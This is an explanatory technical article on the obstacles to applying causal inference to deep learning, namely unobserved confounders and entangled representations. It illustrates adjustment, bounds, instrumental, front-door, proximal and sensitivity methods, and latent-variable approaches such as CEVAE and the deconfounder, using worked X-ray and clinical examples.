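# Why causal inference is hard to apply to deep learning: unobserved confounders and entangled features

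## What does causal inference need, and where does it meet deep learning?

Causal inference is the study of what would happen if someone changed something, such as whether more patients would recover on a new drug or whether a training course would raise employment. Prediction requires only that one thing be a reliable sign of another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them will not stop the rain. Researchers in statistics, epidemiology, economics and computer science developed the methods of causal inference, which work on short lists of named variables, such as a treatment, an outcome and a patient's age.

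Deep learning is the kind of machine learning behind modern image classifiers and language models. It fits neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to large collections of examples until they predict well on new examples of the same kind. The examples consist of pixels or words, mostly with no record of how they were produced. This makes causal inference difficult because common causes in the data go unmeasured and because networks mix the properties of their inputs together when they encode them.

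### Models, interventions and three levels of question

A causal analysis starts with a query, a model that encodes assumptions, and data (Bareinboim, 2025). It shows whether the assumptions and data together are enough to compute an answer.

The model is usually a partial description of a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes and some noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write the rule for a variable V as v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of V's direct causes, or "parents", and u for background factors outside the model. The arrow points one way because changing a parent can change V, but not the reverse.

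An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves all the other rules unchanged. That the other rules stay unchanged is an assumption about the world, and it can fail. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) points out that giving patients a treatment may also change how they behave or report their symptoms, which changes the rule for the outcome too.

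The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels: association (what does seeing X tell us about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if we set X?) and counterfactual (given what did happen, what would Y have been under a different X?). Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug that looks very different at each level. In their example, a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant people usually have hypertension, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to people with hypertension. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else.

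- Association: 74% of the people who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not.
- Intervention: if everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive; if nobody could, 40% would.
- Counterfactual: of the people who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

The drug looks effective in the records because doctors tend to give it to patients with a good prognosis. Resistance is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables (here, treatment and survival) that makes them correlate beyond any effect one has on the other.

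The counterfactual level is the least familiar of the three. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which a player who would win $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, but on this toss tails would have won the player $10,000. Even a perfect experiment generally cannot show what would have happened in a particular case, because nobody can call the same toss both ways, or both treat and not treat the same patient.

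Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, even complete data from one level leave questions at the higher levels open, so collecting more data of the same kind is not enough to answer them. A network that learns from passively collected examples works at the level of association, so using its results to draw conclusions about interventions requires experiments or assumptions.

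### Two hospitals and a scanner mark

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a shared collection. In hospital A, 80% of the images have a small mark left by the scanner, and 40% of the patients are ill. In hospital B, the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each hospital, the mark and the illness are independent.

| X-rays | Number | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, marked | 800 | 320 | 40% |
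| Hospital A, unmarked | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Hospital B, marked | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Hospital B, unmarked | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Both, marked | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |
| Both, unmarked | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

The mark obviously doesn't make people ill, so this case is a useful check on the method. The estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, is the difference between the share of patients who would be ill if every X-ray carried the mark and the share who would be ill if none did. The raw comparison gives 34% against 16%, a gap of 18 percentage points.

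The gap comes from the mix of hospitals on each side. Of the marked images, 80% come from A, so their illness rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Of the unmarked images only 20% come from A, which gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Back-door adjustment removes the difference in mix. It takes the illness rate within each hospital and averages over the hospitals as they occur in the whole collection, with the same weights on both sides:

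P(ill | do(mark)) = Σ P(ill | mark, hospital) × P(hospital) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The sum for unmarked images is identical, so the estimated effect is zero. The name "back door" comes from drawing causes as arrows. Besides any direct arrow from mark to illness, the two are connected by the path mark ← hospital → illness, which is called a back-door path because it has an arrow pointing into the mark. Holding the hospital fixed blocks this path.

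Concluding "no effect" from the table required identification, an argument that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value of the estimand. This argument depends on several conditions. The hospital must be the only common cause of mark and illness, and the data must record which hospital each image came from. Without that record, the 34% and the 16% would fit a harmful mark just as well as a harmless one. Each hospital must also produce both marked and unmarked images, a condition known as overlap or positivity. If A marked every image, the data would contain no unmarked patients from A to compare with the marked ones.

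The intervention must also be well defined. Wang and colleagues cite the "effect of obesity on heart disease" as a standard example of one that isn't, since obesity is not a single treatment that anyone could administer uniformly. "Remove the mark from the image" is clearly well defined, but "make the image look less like one from hospital A" is not.

According to Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, the only breach of these conditions that the data themselves reveal is a combination missing from the sample by chance. Bulbulia distinguishes these gaps from combinations that cannot occur at all, such as a hysterectomy in a biological male. A randomised experiment handles confounding by design. If a coin flip decides which images get the mark, the hospital cannot influence which ones get it. Without randomisation, Bulbulia advises presuming that unmeasured common causes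 exist and working out how strong they would have to be to overturn the result.

The numbers above are invented, but a similar real case is well documented. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Technicians at these sites put metal tokens in the field of view, often in a style specific to the site, and a network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

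A pneumonia network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the two original hospitals.

A drop like that could have other causes, such as differences in how the hospitals labelled their images. Zech and colleagues found more convincing evidence in an experiment where they controlled the strength of the confounding. They drew equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai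 and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those two hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but a gap of that size is well outside the margin of error.

### What a network computes, and three uses of causal inference

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next, from the pixels or words at the start to the prediction at the end. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A representation is a layer's activations taken as a description of the input, sometimes after a change of coordinates that makes the structure easier to see. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the two terms because a representation depends on the analyst's choice of coordinates as well as on what the network computes.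 Neither comes with labels showing what the numbers encode. For example, an X-ray network's activations may encode both the state of the lungs and the make of the scanner, with nothing to show which is which.

Researchers bring causal inference to such systems for three purposes, and they are easy to confuse because the vocabulary is the same.

Causal inference meets deep learning in three places. The first is effect estimation, where researchers ask a question about the world, such as whether a drug prolongs life, and use the network as a statistical tool because it can fit complicated relations or infer a patient's condition from a scan. The second is robust prediction, where they want a classifier that relies on causal features, the properties of the input that cause the label in the world, so that it still works at a hospital with different scanners. The third is internal explanation,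 where they study the network itself to find which of its parts produce a given output.

Pearl's three levels also apply to explaining a model's internals. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Researchers can ask whether some activations correlate with refusal, whether overwriting them changes how often the model refuses, and, for a single prompt on which the model wrongly complied, which change to the activations would have made it refuse. Experimenters can intervene more freely here than doctors can, because they can set any activation to any value, for example by copying it from another input (activation patching).

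### A spurious feature can be a real cause of the output

The scanner mark is a spurious feature because it predicts illness in the training data without causing it. The mark can still have a causal role in the network. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a program's inputs should be treated as causes of its output, regardless of how the things they represent are causally related outside the computer.

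In the two-hospital example, a network trained on the pooled collection with only the mark to go on will learn to output 34% for marked images and 16% for unmarked ones. Painting a mark onto an unmarked image will then always raise the output by 18 points, though the patient is no more ill. The mark has a real effect on the classifier's output, even though adjustment showed that its association with illness was spurious. An engineer who reports that "the network relies on the scanner mark" is therefore making a true causal claim about the network.

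The reverse error is also possible. Janzing and colleagues consider a program that reads two inputs and returns the first, run on data in which the two are always equal. The second input predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. One proposed method of scoring features, which fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the ones present, gives the second input half the credit. Correlation with the output is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a feature, in the sense that altering the feature's encoding alters the output. Showing that requires altering the encoding.

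*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which we can infer a real-world cause from an effect inside a model. The features must include every relevant variable and nothing caused by the outcome, the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, and independences in the data must reflect the causal structure rather than accidental cancellation. Under these conditions, switching a feature changes the model's average prediction if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. In the example, a network that receives both the hospital and the mark would ignore the mark, but without the hospital, the mark has its 18-point effect. The paper finds more generally that when causes are unobserved, features that stand in for them affect the prediction, and other features can too. The conditions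 are hard to meet for a table of medical records, and for raw images it is hard to say what "every relevant variable" would mean.

### The two obstacles

Unobserved confounders mainly cause problems in effect estimation, where they directly bias the estimate, and in robust prediction, where they are often the reason a spurious feature is predictive. Recording the most obvious confounder may not be enough. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia rates in the two groups were 41.1% and 32.8%, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Adjusting for the hospital would not have removed this confounder. Unobserved confounders are less of a problem when explaining a network's internals, because one can record every activation, but activations that share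 an earlier cause still correlate without either causing the other.

The other obstacle is entangled representations, in which each coordinate or direction responds to several underlying properties. Causal methods take the variables as given, but Schölkopf and colleagues describe an image as an unknown function of the underlying variables, X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), and a small change in one variable can alter many pixels. In the pneumonia study, information identifying the hospital was spread across the image in this way. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the image's origin with at least 95% certainty, so erasing the metal token would have achieved little. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, networks built to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia still picked up the source of the data after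 the researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

For robust prediction, this means that the representation may have no separate "hospital" part to discard. For internal explanation, it means that changing one direction in the activations may change several properties at once, as Joshi and colleagues warn about directions that make a model more likely to refuse. Effect estimation avoids the problem if the treatment, the outcome and the confounders are all recorded as named columns in a table, but not if any of them has to be extracted from a scan or a doctor's notes.

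## Why can observational data not make up for an unmeasured common cause?

Adjustment worked in the X-ray example because the table had a column for the hospital. Real data often lack such a column. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, give two reasons: some variables, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, are hard to measure, and researchers sometimes fail to record others that they could have measured. Suppose someone deletes the hospital column. This is what remains:

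| X-rays | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 340 | 660 | 34% |
| Unmarked | 160 | 840 | 16% |

### Two models that fit the same table

One explanation of these numbers is the original one, in which one of two hospitals has more illness and leaves more marks, and the mark has no effect. We can call this the harmless-mark model.

In the harmful-mark model, which has no hospitals, a coin flip decides whether an image gets a mark. The mark itself then raises the patient's probability of falling ill from 16% to 34%.

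| | Harmless mark | Harmful mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ill among marked images | 34% | 34% |
| Ill among unmarked images | 16% | 16% |
| Ill if every image had a mark | 25% | 34% |
| Ill if no image had a mark | 25% | 16% |
| Effect of the mark | 0 | 18 points |

We reject the harmful-mark model only because we already know that scanner marks don't make people ill. If the columns were "took the drug" and "recovered", both models would be reasonable.

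A million more X-rays would make the 34% and 16% estimates more precise, but they wouldn't show which model is right, because both predict exactly those figures. A larger network wouldn't help either, because training pushes it towards the best available prediction of illness. Under both models, that prediction is 34% for marked images and 16% for unmarked ones, so the trained network would be the same.

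The absence of a correlation is no more informative about cause than its presence. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment and a recovery that behave like two independent coin flips. These frequencies fit a model in which the treatment does nothing, but they also fit one in which treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. In the second model, a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment, but they never get it in the ordinary course of events.

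### What the table can still rule out

The table does exclude some answers. Consider the share of patients who would be ill if every image had a mark. Half of the images already have one, and 34% of those patients are ill. Nobody has observed the other half with a mark, so their illness rate could be anything from 0 to 1:

P(ill | do(mark)) = 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.17 to 0.67

The same reasoning applies to removing the mark:

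P(ill | do(no mark)) = 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.08 to 0.58

The effect is the difference between the two, so it lies between 0.17 − 0.58 = −0.41 and 0.67 − 0.08 = +0.59.

James Robins and Charles Manski independently derived these bounds around 1990. According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014), the bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the interval always has a width of 1, half that of the range from −1 to +1 possible without data. The interval always contains zero, so without further assumptions even unlimited observational data can't show whether a treatment helps or harms.

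Adding an assumption can narrow the bounds on an effect considerably. Richardson and colleagues use a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not. In each group 500 died, so the death rate was 48 percentage points lower among those who took the drug. Without further assumptions, the drug's effect on the probability of death could be anywhere from −0.70 to +0.30. If we assume that the patients who chose AZT were in no better health than the others, meaning that they would have died at least as often under the same treatment, the upper bound drops to −0.48 and the drug must be saving lives. But the data can't confirm this assumption, because it concerns what would have happened to patients under the treatment they didn't get.

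A similar argument applies to the X-ray table. Suppose patients with marked images would be at least as prone to illness as the others if both groups had marks, and also if neither did. Then the effect is at most 18 points, as in the harmful-mark model. If a mark never cures anyone, the effect is at least 0 points, as in the harmless-mark model.

### The hierarchy theorems

The X-ray table illustrates a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one of Pearl's levels are almost never enough to answer every question at the levels above. "Almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

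Observed frequencies alone never determine the effects of interventions, because for any model there is another with the same frequencies and different effects. If the model's variables are correlated, one can build a rival in which a single hidden common cause produces all the correlations. If they are not correlated, one can add a dependence that cancels out in the observed frequencies, as in the coin-flip example.

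This result guarantees only that some causal question will stay unanswered, so a particular question may still be answerable. It also applies only if we make no assumptions about the model, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result for causal inference.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that the theorem still applies to neural networks, even though these can approximate practically any function. They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. They prove that for every structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. They also prove that for almost every such model, training a neural causal model to match the observed data does not guarantee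 that it predicts the effects of interventions correctly. A more expressive network doesn't solve the problem, because the candidates already include both the correct model and incorrect ones that fit the data equally well.

A causal diagram does help. It shows which variables directly cause which others and which pairs share an unrecorded cause. Xia and colleagues prove that a diagram and the data together determine an effect if and only if all networks that follow the diagram and fit the data give the same effect. One can test this by training two such networks, pushing one towards the largest possible effect and the other towards the smallest. If they end up with the same effect, the data and the diagram determine it.

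Xia and colleagues tried this on eight diagrams, four of which determine the effect. The gap between the two networks shrank towards zero in those four, but grew quickly and stayed large in the others. One of the others describes the X-ray table without its hospital column, with a cause, an outcome and a hidden common cause of both. Two perfectly trained networks would reach −0.41 and +0.59 on that table.

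The experiments also included an ordinary generative model that used no diagram. With more samples, it fitted the observed data better, but its estimate of the effect stayed wrong except in the one case where observing and intervening give the same answer.

None of this shows where the diagram should come from. The theorems also apply to networks trained on passive records of the variables themselves. A language model's training text includes reports of clinical trials, which describe interventions, and the model could repeat what it has read there without contradicting the theorems.

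### Instruments: looking for an accidental lottery

Statisticians have several ways around a hidden confounder, and each relies on an assumption in place of the missing data. One is to use an instrumental variable, which influences the cause at random. Suppose that the technicians' rota is unrelated to which patients come in, and that the early-shift technician leaves a mark on 70% of images while the late-shift technician marks 30%. If the mark is harmless, the illness rate should be the same on both shifts. If each mark adds 18 percentage points of risk, the early shift should have 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 points more illness. Dividing the difference in illness rates by the difference in marking rates gives the effect of a mark.

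For this to work, the rota must change how often marks occur, affect illness only through the mark, and share no unmeasured cause with illness. Only the first condition can be checked directly in the data. Even if all three hold, the average effect is still undetermined, and Xia and colleagues include the instrument's diagram among the four for which this is so. The division gives the right answer under a further assumption, for example that the mark has the same effect on everybody.

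Image and text collections could meet these conditions if they came with a record of something like the rota. Finding an instrument in the pixels is much harder, because most visible properties of a scan depend on the patient or the hospital.

Deliberately randomising a treatment is better than relying on accidental randomisation. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that fit a model to a large observational dataset, then use a small randomised experiment to estimate and correct the model's error. These methods require the treatment to work the same way for the people in both datasets, and they can't be used on past data if nobody ran an experiment.

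### Front-door adjustment: measuring the step in between

Front-door adjustment uses a measured variable that lies between the cause and the outcome. In the usual example, smoking deposits tar in the lungs, and the tar causes cancer. Some hidden trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but if it affects tar only through smoking, researchers can work out the effect of smoking on cancer in two steps.

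Here is an invented example in which half the population smokes. Tar is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers.

| | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 30% | 20% |
| Non-smokers | 15% | 5% |

The raw cancer rates are 28% for smokers and 7% for non-smokers, a gap of 21 points. But tar adds 10 points in both rows, and smoking makes tar 60 points more common, so smoking adds only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The other 15 come from the hidden trait. In the general formula, which Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Causal Learning*, give as follows, x′ runs over all values of the cause and z over all values of the variable in between:

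P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The calculation above works only if all of smoking's effect on cancer passes through tar, no unmeasured cause affects both smoking and tar, and any link between tar and cancer other than tar's own effect runs through smoking. If smoking also caused cancer in some way that didn't involve tar, the calculation would miss that part.

The scanner mark has no plausible intermediate step. A written report could be one in other cases, for example if a radiologist describes a scan and a surgeon then decides on an operation using only the report. But the formula also requires every value of the intermediate variable to occur with every value of the cause, and hardly any two reports are identical. An analyst would have to group the reports into a few categories, and any detail lost could have influenced the surgeon.

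### Two imperfect proxies for the confounder

If the hospital isn't recorded, other data may roughly indicate it. Suppose the day clerk and the night clerk each guess the hospital from separate paperwork. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other, the mark and the illness.

Adjusting for one clerk's guess as if it were the true hospital removes only part of the problem. The spurious gap falls from 18 points to about 13, because each group that the clerk labels "A" still contains some patients from B. With both guesses, however, a pattern appears:

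| X-rays | Night clerk guesses A | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, day clerk guesses A | 76% | 38% |
| Marked, day clerk guesses B | 50% | 25% |
| Unmarked, day clerk guesses A | 50% | 25% |
| Unmarked, day clerk guesses B | 24% | 12% |

In each row, the illness rate is half the share of images that the night clerk assigns to A. So if we give each image the night clerk assigns to A a score of 50% and every other image a score of 0, the average score equals the illness rate in all four groups. The night clerk assigns half of the whole collection to A, so the predicted illness rate is 25%. The same scores apply to marked and unmarked images, so the estimated effect of the mark is zero, and we can calculate this without knowing the true hospital. If the mark did have an effect, marked and unmarked images would need different scores.

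This approach is called proximal causal inference. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) argues for it because measured variables are, at best, proxies for a study's true confounders. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, list the conditions. Once the confounders are held fixed, the two proxies must be unrelated to each other, one must be unrelated to the treatment, and the other must be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same treatment. Both must also carry enough information about the hidden confounder. If the confounder is categorical, for example, each proxy generally needs at least as many categories as it has. For continuous confounders there is no simple count, and *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) compares dimensions only as a rule of thumb.

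Chen and colleagues tested whether clinical notes could supply the proxies. They treated a diagnosis as the hidden confounder and asked language models whether a patient's notes suggested it. If both proxies come from the same note, anything unusual about that note affects both. In a fully simulated test with a true effect of 1.3, using separate texts gave estimates of 1.304 and 1.343, while using the same text gave 1.430 and 1.407. The notes must also date from before the treatment, since later ones may reflect its results.

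The researchers then used real notes from intensive-care patients, with a simulated treatment and outcome so that they knew the right answer. They took the two proxies from different kinds of notes, such as heart-scan reports and nursing notes, and ran a check that stops the analysis if the proxies are unrelated or too closely related. Bias was low in the two cases that passed. The check rejected a combination of radiology and nursing notes, and when the researchers read some of these, they found patients whose lung cancer had influenced both texts. It also rejected a test on hypertension, where the two language models were right only 49% and 52% of the time.

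These results are encouraging, but the simulation was built so that the chosen diagnosis was the only hidden confounder, and nobody could guarantee that for real treatments. The conditions are untestable, and the check only catches serious violations. The method also needed dates and note types to separate the texts. With only one X-ray per patient, both proxies would come from the same pixels, which is the same mistake as taking them from one note.

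### Sensitivity analysis: how strong would the confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis doesn't try to recover the effect. It asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the association. In the X-ray table, illness is 0.34 / 0.16 = 2.125 times as common with a mark as without one. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a confounder by two ratios. Here, one is how many times more common some level of the confounder is among marked images than among unmarked ones (call it a), and the other is how many times higher the illness rate is at the confounder's worst level than at its best (b). They prove that the confounder can inflate the observed ratio by at most

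a × b / (a + b − 1)

To explain away a ratio R completely, at least one of a and b must reach R + √(R × (R − 1)), a threshold now called the E-value. For the X-rays it is

2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125) ≈ 3.67

The missing hospital variable passes this threshold. Hospital A supplied 80% of the marked images and 20% of the unmarked ones, so a = 4. Its illness rate is 40%, against 10% in hospital B, so b = 4. The variable could therefore inflate the association by a factor of at most 16 / 7 ≈ 2.29, which is more than the observed ratio of 2.125. A confounder with both ratios equal to 2 could inflate it by a factor of at most 1.33, which would leave a true ratio of at least 1.59.

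The formula holds for any kind of confounder, or for several at once, but deciding which values of a and b are realistic requires knowledge from elsewhere. The approach famously succeeded in 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued that if smoking didn't cause lung cancer, some unknown factor would have to be at least as strongly associated with the disease as smoking was, and such a factor was hard to imagine.

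To judge whether 3.67 is large, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends comparing it with the associations of variables measured in the same study or in earlier ones. With a table of medical records, a researcher can ask whether an unknown factor is likely to matter more than age or smoking. A collection of images with no other recorded variables provides no such comparison, and its confounders can be very large. In the data of Zech and colleagues, for example, pneumonia was more than 28 times as common at one hospital system as at another.

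### Why training data are a hard case

All of these methods start from named variables. Proxy methods require the analyst to sort measured variables correctly into common causes and two kinds of proxies, as *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) explains. Training data for a deep network usually consists only of pixels or words, from which someone would first have to extract the variables. In web text, the writer's age, first language and social circle may influence both their word choice and the opinion they express, but few web pages record this information.

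An analyst can't adjust for everything by comparing only X-rays with identical pixels, because the mark is made of pixels too. Identical images either all have the mark or all lack it, so the analyst can't compare images with it to images without it. Cropping out the mark doesn't help much, because no two of the remaining images would be exactly alike. The analyst would have to decide which differences between images to ignore, and that again requires knowing which properties matter.

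The way the data were selected causes a separate problem, which can arise even without a common cause. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 X-rays have a mark and 20% of the patients are ill, with no connection between the two. Someone building a dataset keeps every image that is marked or shows illness, and a quarter of the rest:

| X-rays | Originally | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, ill | 40 | 40 |
| Marked, healthy | 160 | 160 |
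| Unmarked, ill | 160 | 160 |
| Unmarked, healthy | 640 | 160 |

In the dataset, 20% of patients with marked images are ill, compared with 50% of those with unmarked images. The mark now looks protective, and adding a column for the hospital would not correct this. If the person had written down the selection rule, an analyst could count each unmarked healthy image four times and recover the original rates. Without the rule, the kept images could have come from many different original collections.

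Even the bounds from −0.41 to +0.59 that Richardson and colleagues derive depend on having a random sample of the population of interest. Large training collections are rarely random samples of any well-defined population. People chose what to photograph or write, website operators chose what to publish, and developers filtered the result, mostly without recording what they left out.

Images and text have one advantage over a small table because they often contain many traces of the missing variable. A network could identify the hospital from an X-ray almost perfectly, and this has led researchers to try to infer hidden confounders with neural networks.

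## Can a neural network work out the missing confounder for itself?

If a network can tell which hospital took an X-ray, it might also be able to infer a confounder missing from the data, so that an analyst can adjust for it. Researchers have tried to reconstruct hidden confounders from noisy proxies and from patterns among several treatments. Others train a network to compress data that probably contain the confounders, such as a patient's notes, into a few numbers to adjust for.

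### An autoencoder for hidden confounders

A variational autoencoder is two networks trained together. An encoder turns each record into a short list of hidden numbers, with some uncertainty, and a decoder reconstructs the record from them. Because the list is short, the numbers have to summarise what the columns have in common.

Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, adapted this design to confounding. In their example, socioeconomic status affects both a patient's access to medication and the patient's health, and income and place of residence are proxies for it. Their causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) has a decoder arranged like the causal diagram. The hidden numbers z generate the proxies and the treatment t, and z and t together generate the outcome y. After training, the effect comes from back-door adjustment,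 with z in place of the missing column:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z)

Older proxy methods had guarantees only if the confounder had a known number of categories or all relations were linear with normally distributed noise. Louizos and colleagues hoped that neural networks would remove the need to know such things in advance.

The researchers tested the CEVAE on American records of 11,984 pairs of same-sex twins who each weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death within a year. Because the records cover both twins, the true average effect is known: 16.4% of the heavier twins died and 18.9% of the lighter ones, a difference of −2.5 percentage points. To imitate an observational study, they hid one twin from each pair, with a probability that depended mainly on the length of the pregnancy. They then replaced the pregnancy length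 with three noisy copies, flipping each bit with a probability between 5% and 50%.

With little noise, the CEVAE estimated the average effect slightly less accurately than methods that used the copies directly. With more noise it was much more accurate than those methods, and its error was still low when the noise reached 50%. But bits flipped half the time carry no information, so the network can't have recovered the pregnancy length from them. Louizos and colleagues mention that other columns, such as one recording a cervical condition that leads to early birth, may also act as proxies. Either those columns supplied the missing information, or the estimate was accurate for some reason other than the network recovering the confounder.

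The method has limited theoretical support. Louizos and colleagues prove that if the model recovers the joint distribution of the hidden and observed variables, it also recovers the effect. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) objects that this assumes the difficult part, because nobody observes the confounder. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that little theory existed on when such autoencoders find the true model.

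### Where the autoencoder fails

In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) required only that the CEVAE's estimated effect approach the true effect as the amount of data grows. This is an easier task than making its hidden numbers match the real confounder.

A neural network usually does work out the missing confounder when the data is linear with normally distributed noise. Rissanen and Marttinen proved this for a linear model with one hidden number, provided that training finds the best solution, and a larger neural model also converged to the right answer in their experiments. But a linear model with two hidden numbers sometimes arrived at the wrong effect, depending on its starting values. Its score on the training objective was indistinguishable from that of a correct model, so a user could not have detected the error from the score.

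They then made every variable binary, including the confounder, but kept the CEVAE's normally distributed hidden numbers. Its estimates were reasonable but didn't converge to the true effect as the sample grew, while those from a formula designed for categorical variables did. A CEVAE with a binary hidden variable could find the true effect, though training sometimes got stuck. So the user has to know what kind of variable the confounder is, and the method was meant to avoid needing that knowledge.

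Redundant proxies cause another failure. The training objective rewards the network for reconstructing every column, so when the researchers added near-copies of the two proxies, the proxies counted twice. The hidden numbers then represented the proxies instead of the confounder, and the estimate matched the one from adjusting for the proxies directly. This is the same mistake as trusting one clerk's guess about the hospital. Halving the weight on the proxies fixed the problem, but lowering it towards zero gave the raw, unadjusted comparison.

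Images are redundant because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. Rissanen and Marttinen used generated images of handwritten digits and one simple numerical variable as proxies. At full weight, the estimates didn't settle even after 500 passes through the data. At weights of 0.1 and 0.01 they were slightly wrong, and at 0.05 they were almost exactly right. The researchers knew 0.05 was the right weight only because they had simulated the treatment and outcome themselves. With real X-rays, every weight would give a different estimate, and researchers couldn't tell which one to believe.

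### The deconfounder: looking for patterns among many causes

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, looked for evidence of the confounder in the treatments themselves. They imagine a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because action films cast certain actors and tend to earn more than comedies. Genre also creates a pattern in the cast lists, because actors who make action films often appear together.

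Their method, called the deconfounder, has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the casts. This is a model with a hidden variable for each film, chosen so that the actors' appearances are independent of each other once the hidden variable is fixed.
2. Infer the hidden variable for each film from its cast.
3. Estimate the actors' effects on revenue, adjusting for the inferred variable as a substitute for the confounder.

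An analyst can check the factor model by hiding part of each cast and testing how well the model predicts the hidden actors. The method also assumes that no unobserved confounder affects just one actor, because one that did would leave no pattern among the others. This assumption cannot be tested, but Wang and Blei argued that it is weaker than assuming no unobserved confounders.

The proposal started a long dispute. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) showed that even a perfect factor model is generally not enough to identify causal effects. Suppose, for example, that 80% of films are action films and the rest are comedies, but one cast appears equally often in both. Half of this cast's films are hits. Even if the factor model has learned all the genre frequencies correctly, it doesn't determine which of this cast's films belong to which genre.

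| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits among this cast's action films | 100% | 0% |
| Hits among this cast's comedies | 0% | 100% |
| Hits among all this cast's films | 50% | 50% |
| Hits if every film had this cast | 80% | 20% |

Both explanations fit the data. D'Amour proved that without restrictions on how the outcome depends on the causes and the confounder, the data cannot determine the effects if there is any confounding. In another of D'Amour's examples, where all relations are linear, the same data fit both effects with the wrong sign and effects nearly twice the true size. This uncertainty can remain no matter how many causes one adds.

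If there are enough actors, the cast may reveal the genre exactly. But then each cast appears in only one genre, so overlap fails and nobody can compare the same cast in an action film and a comedy. If the cast instead leaves the genre uncertain, the data don't show how this confounder relates to the outcome.

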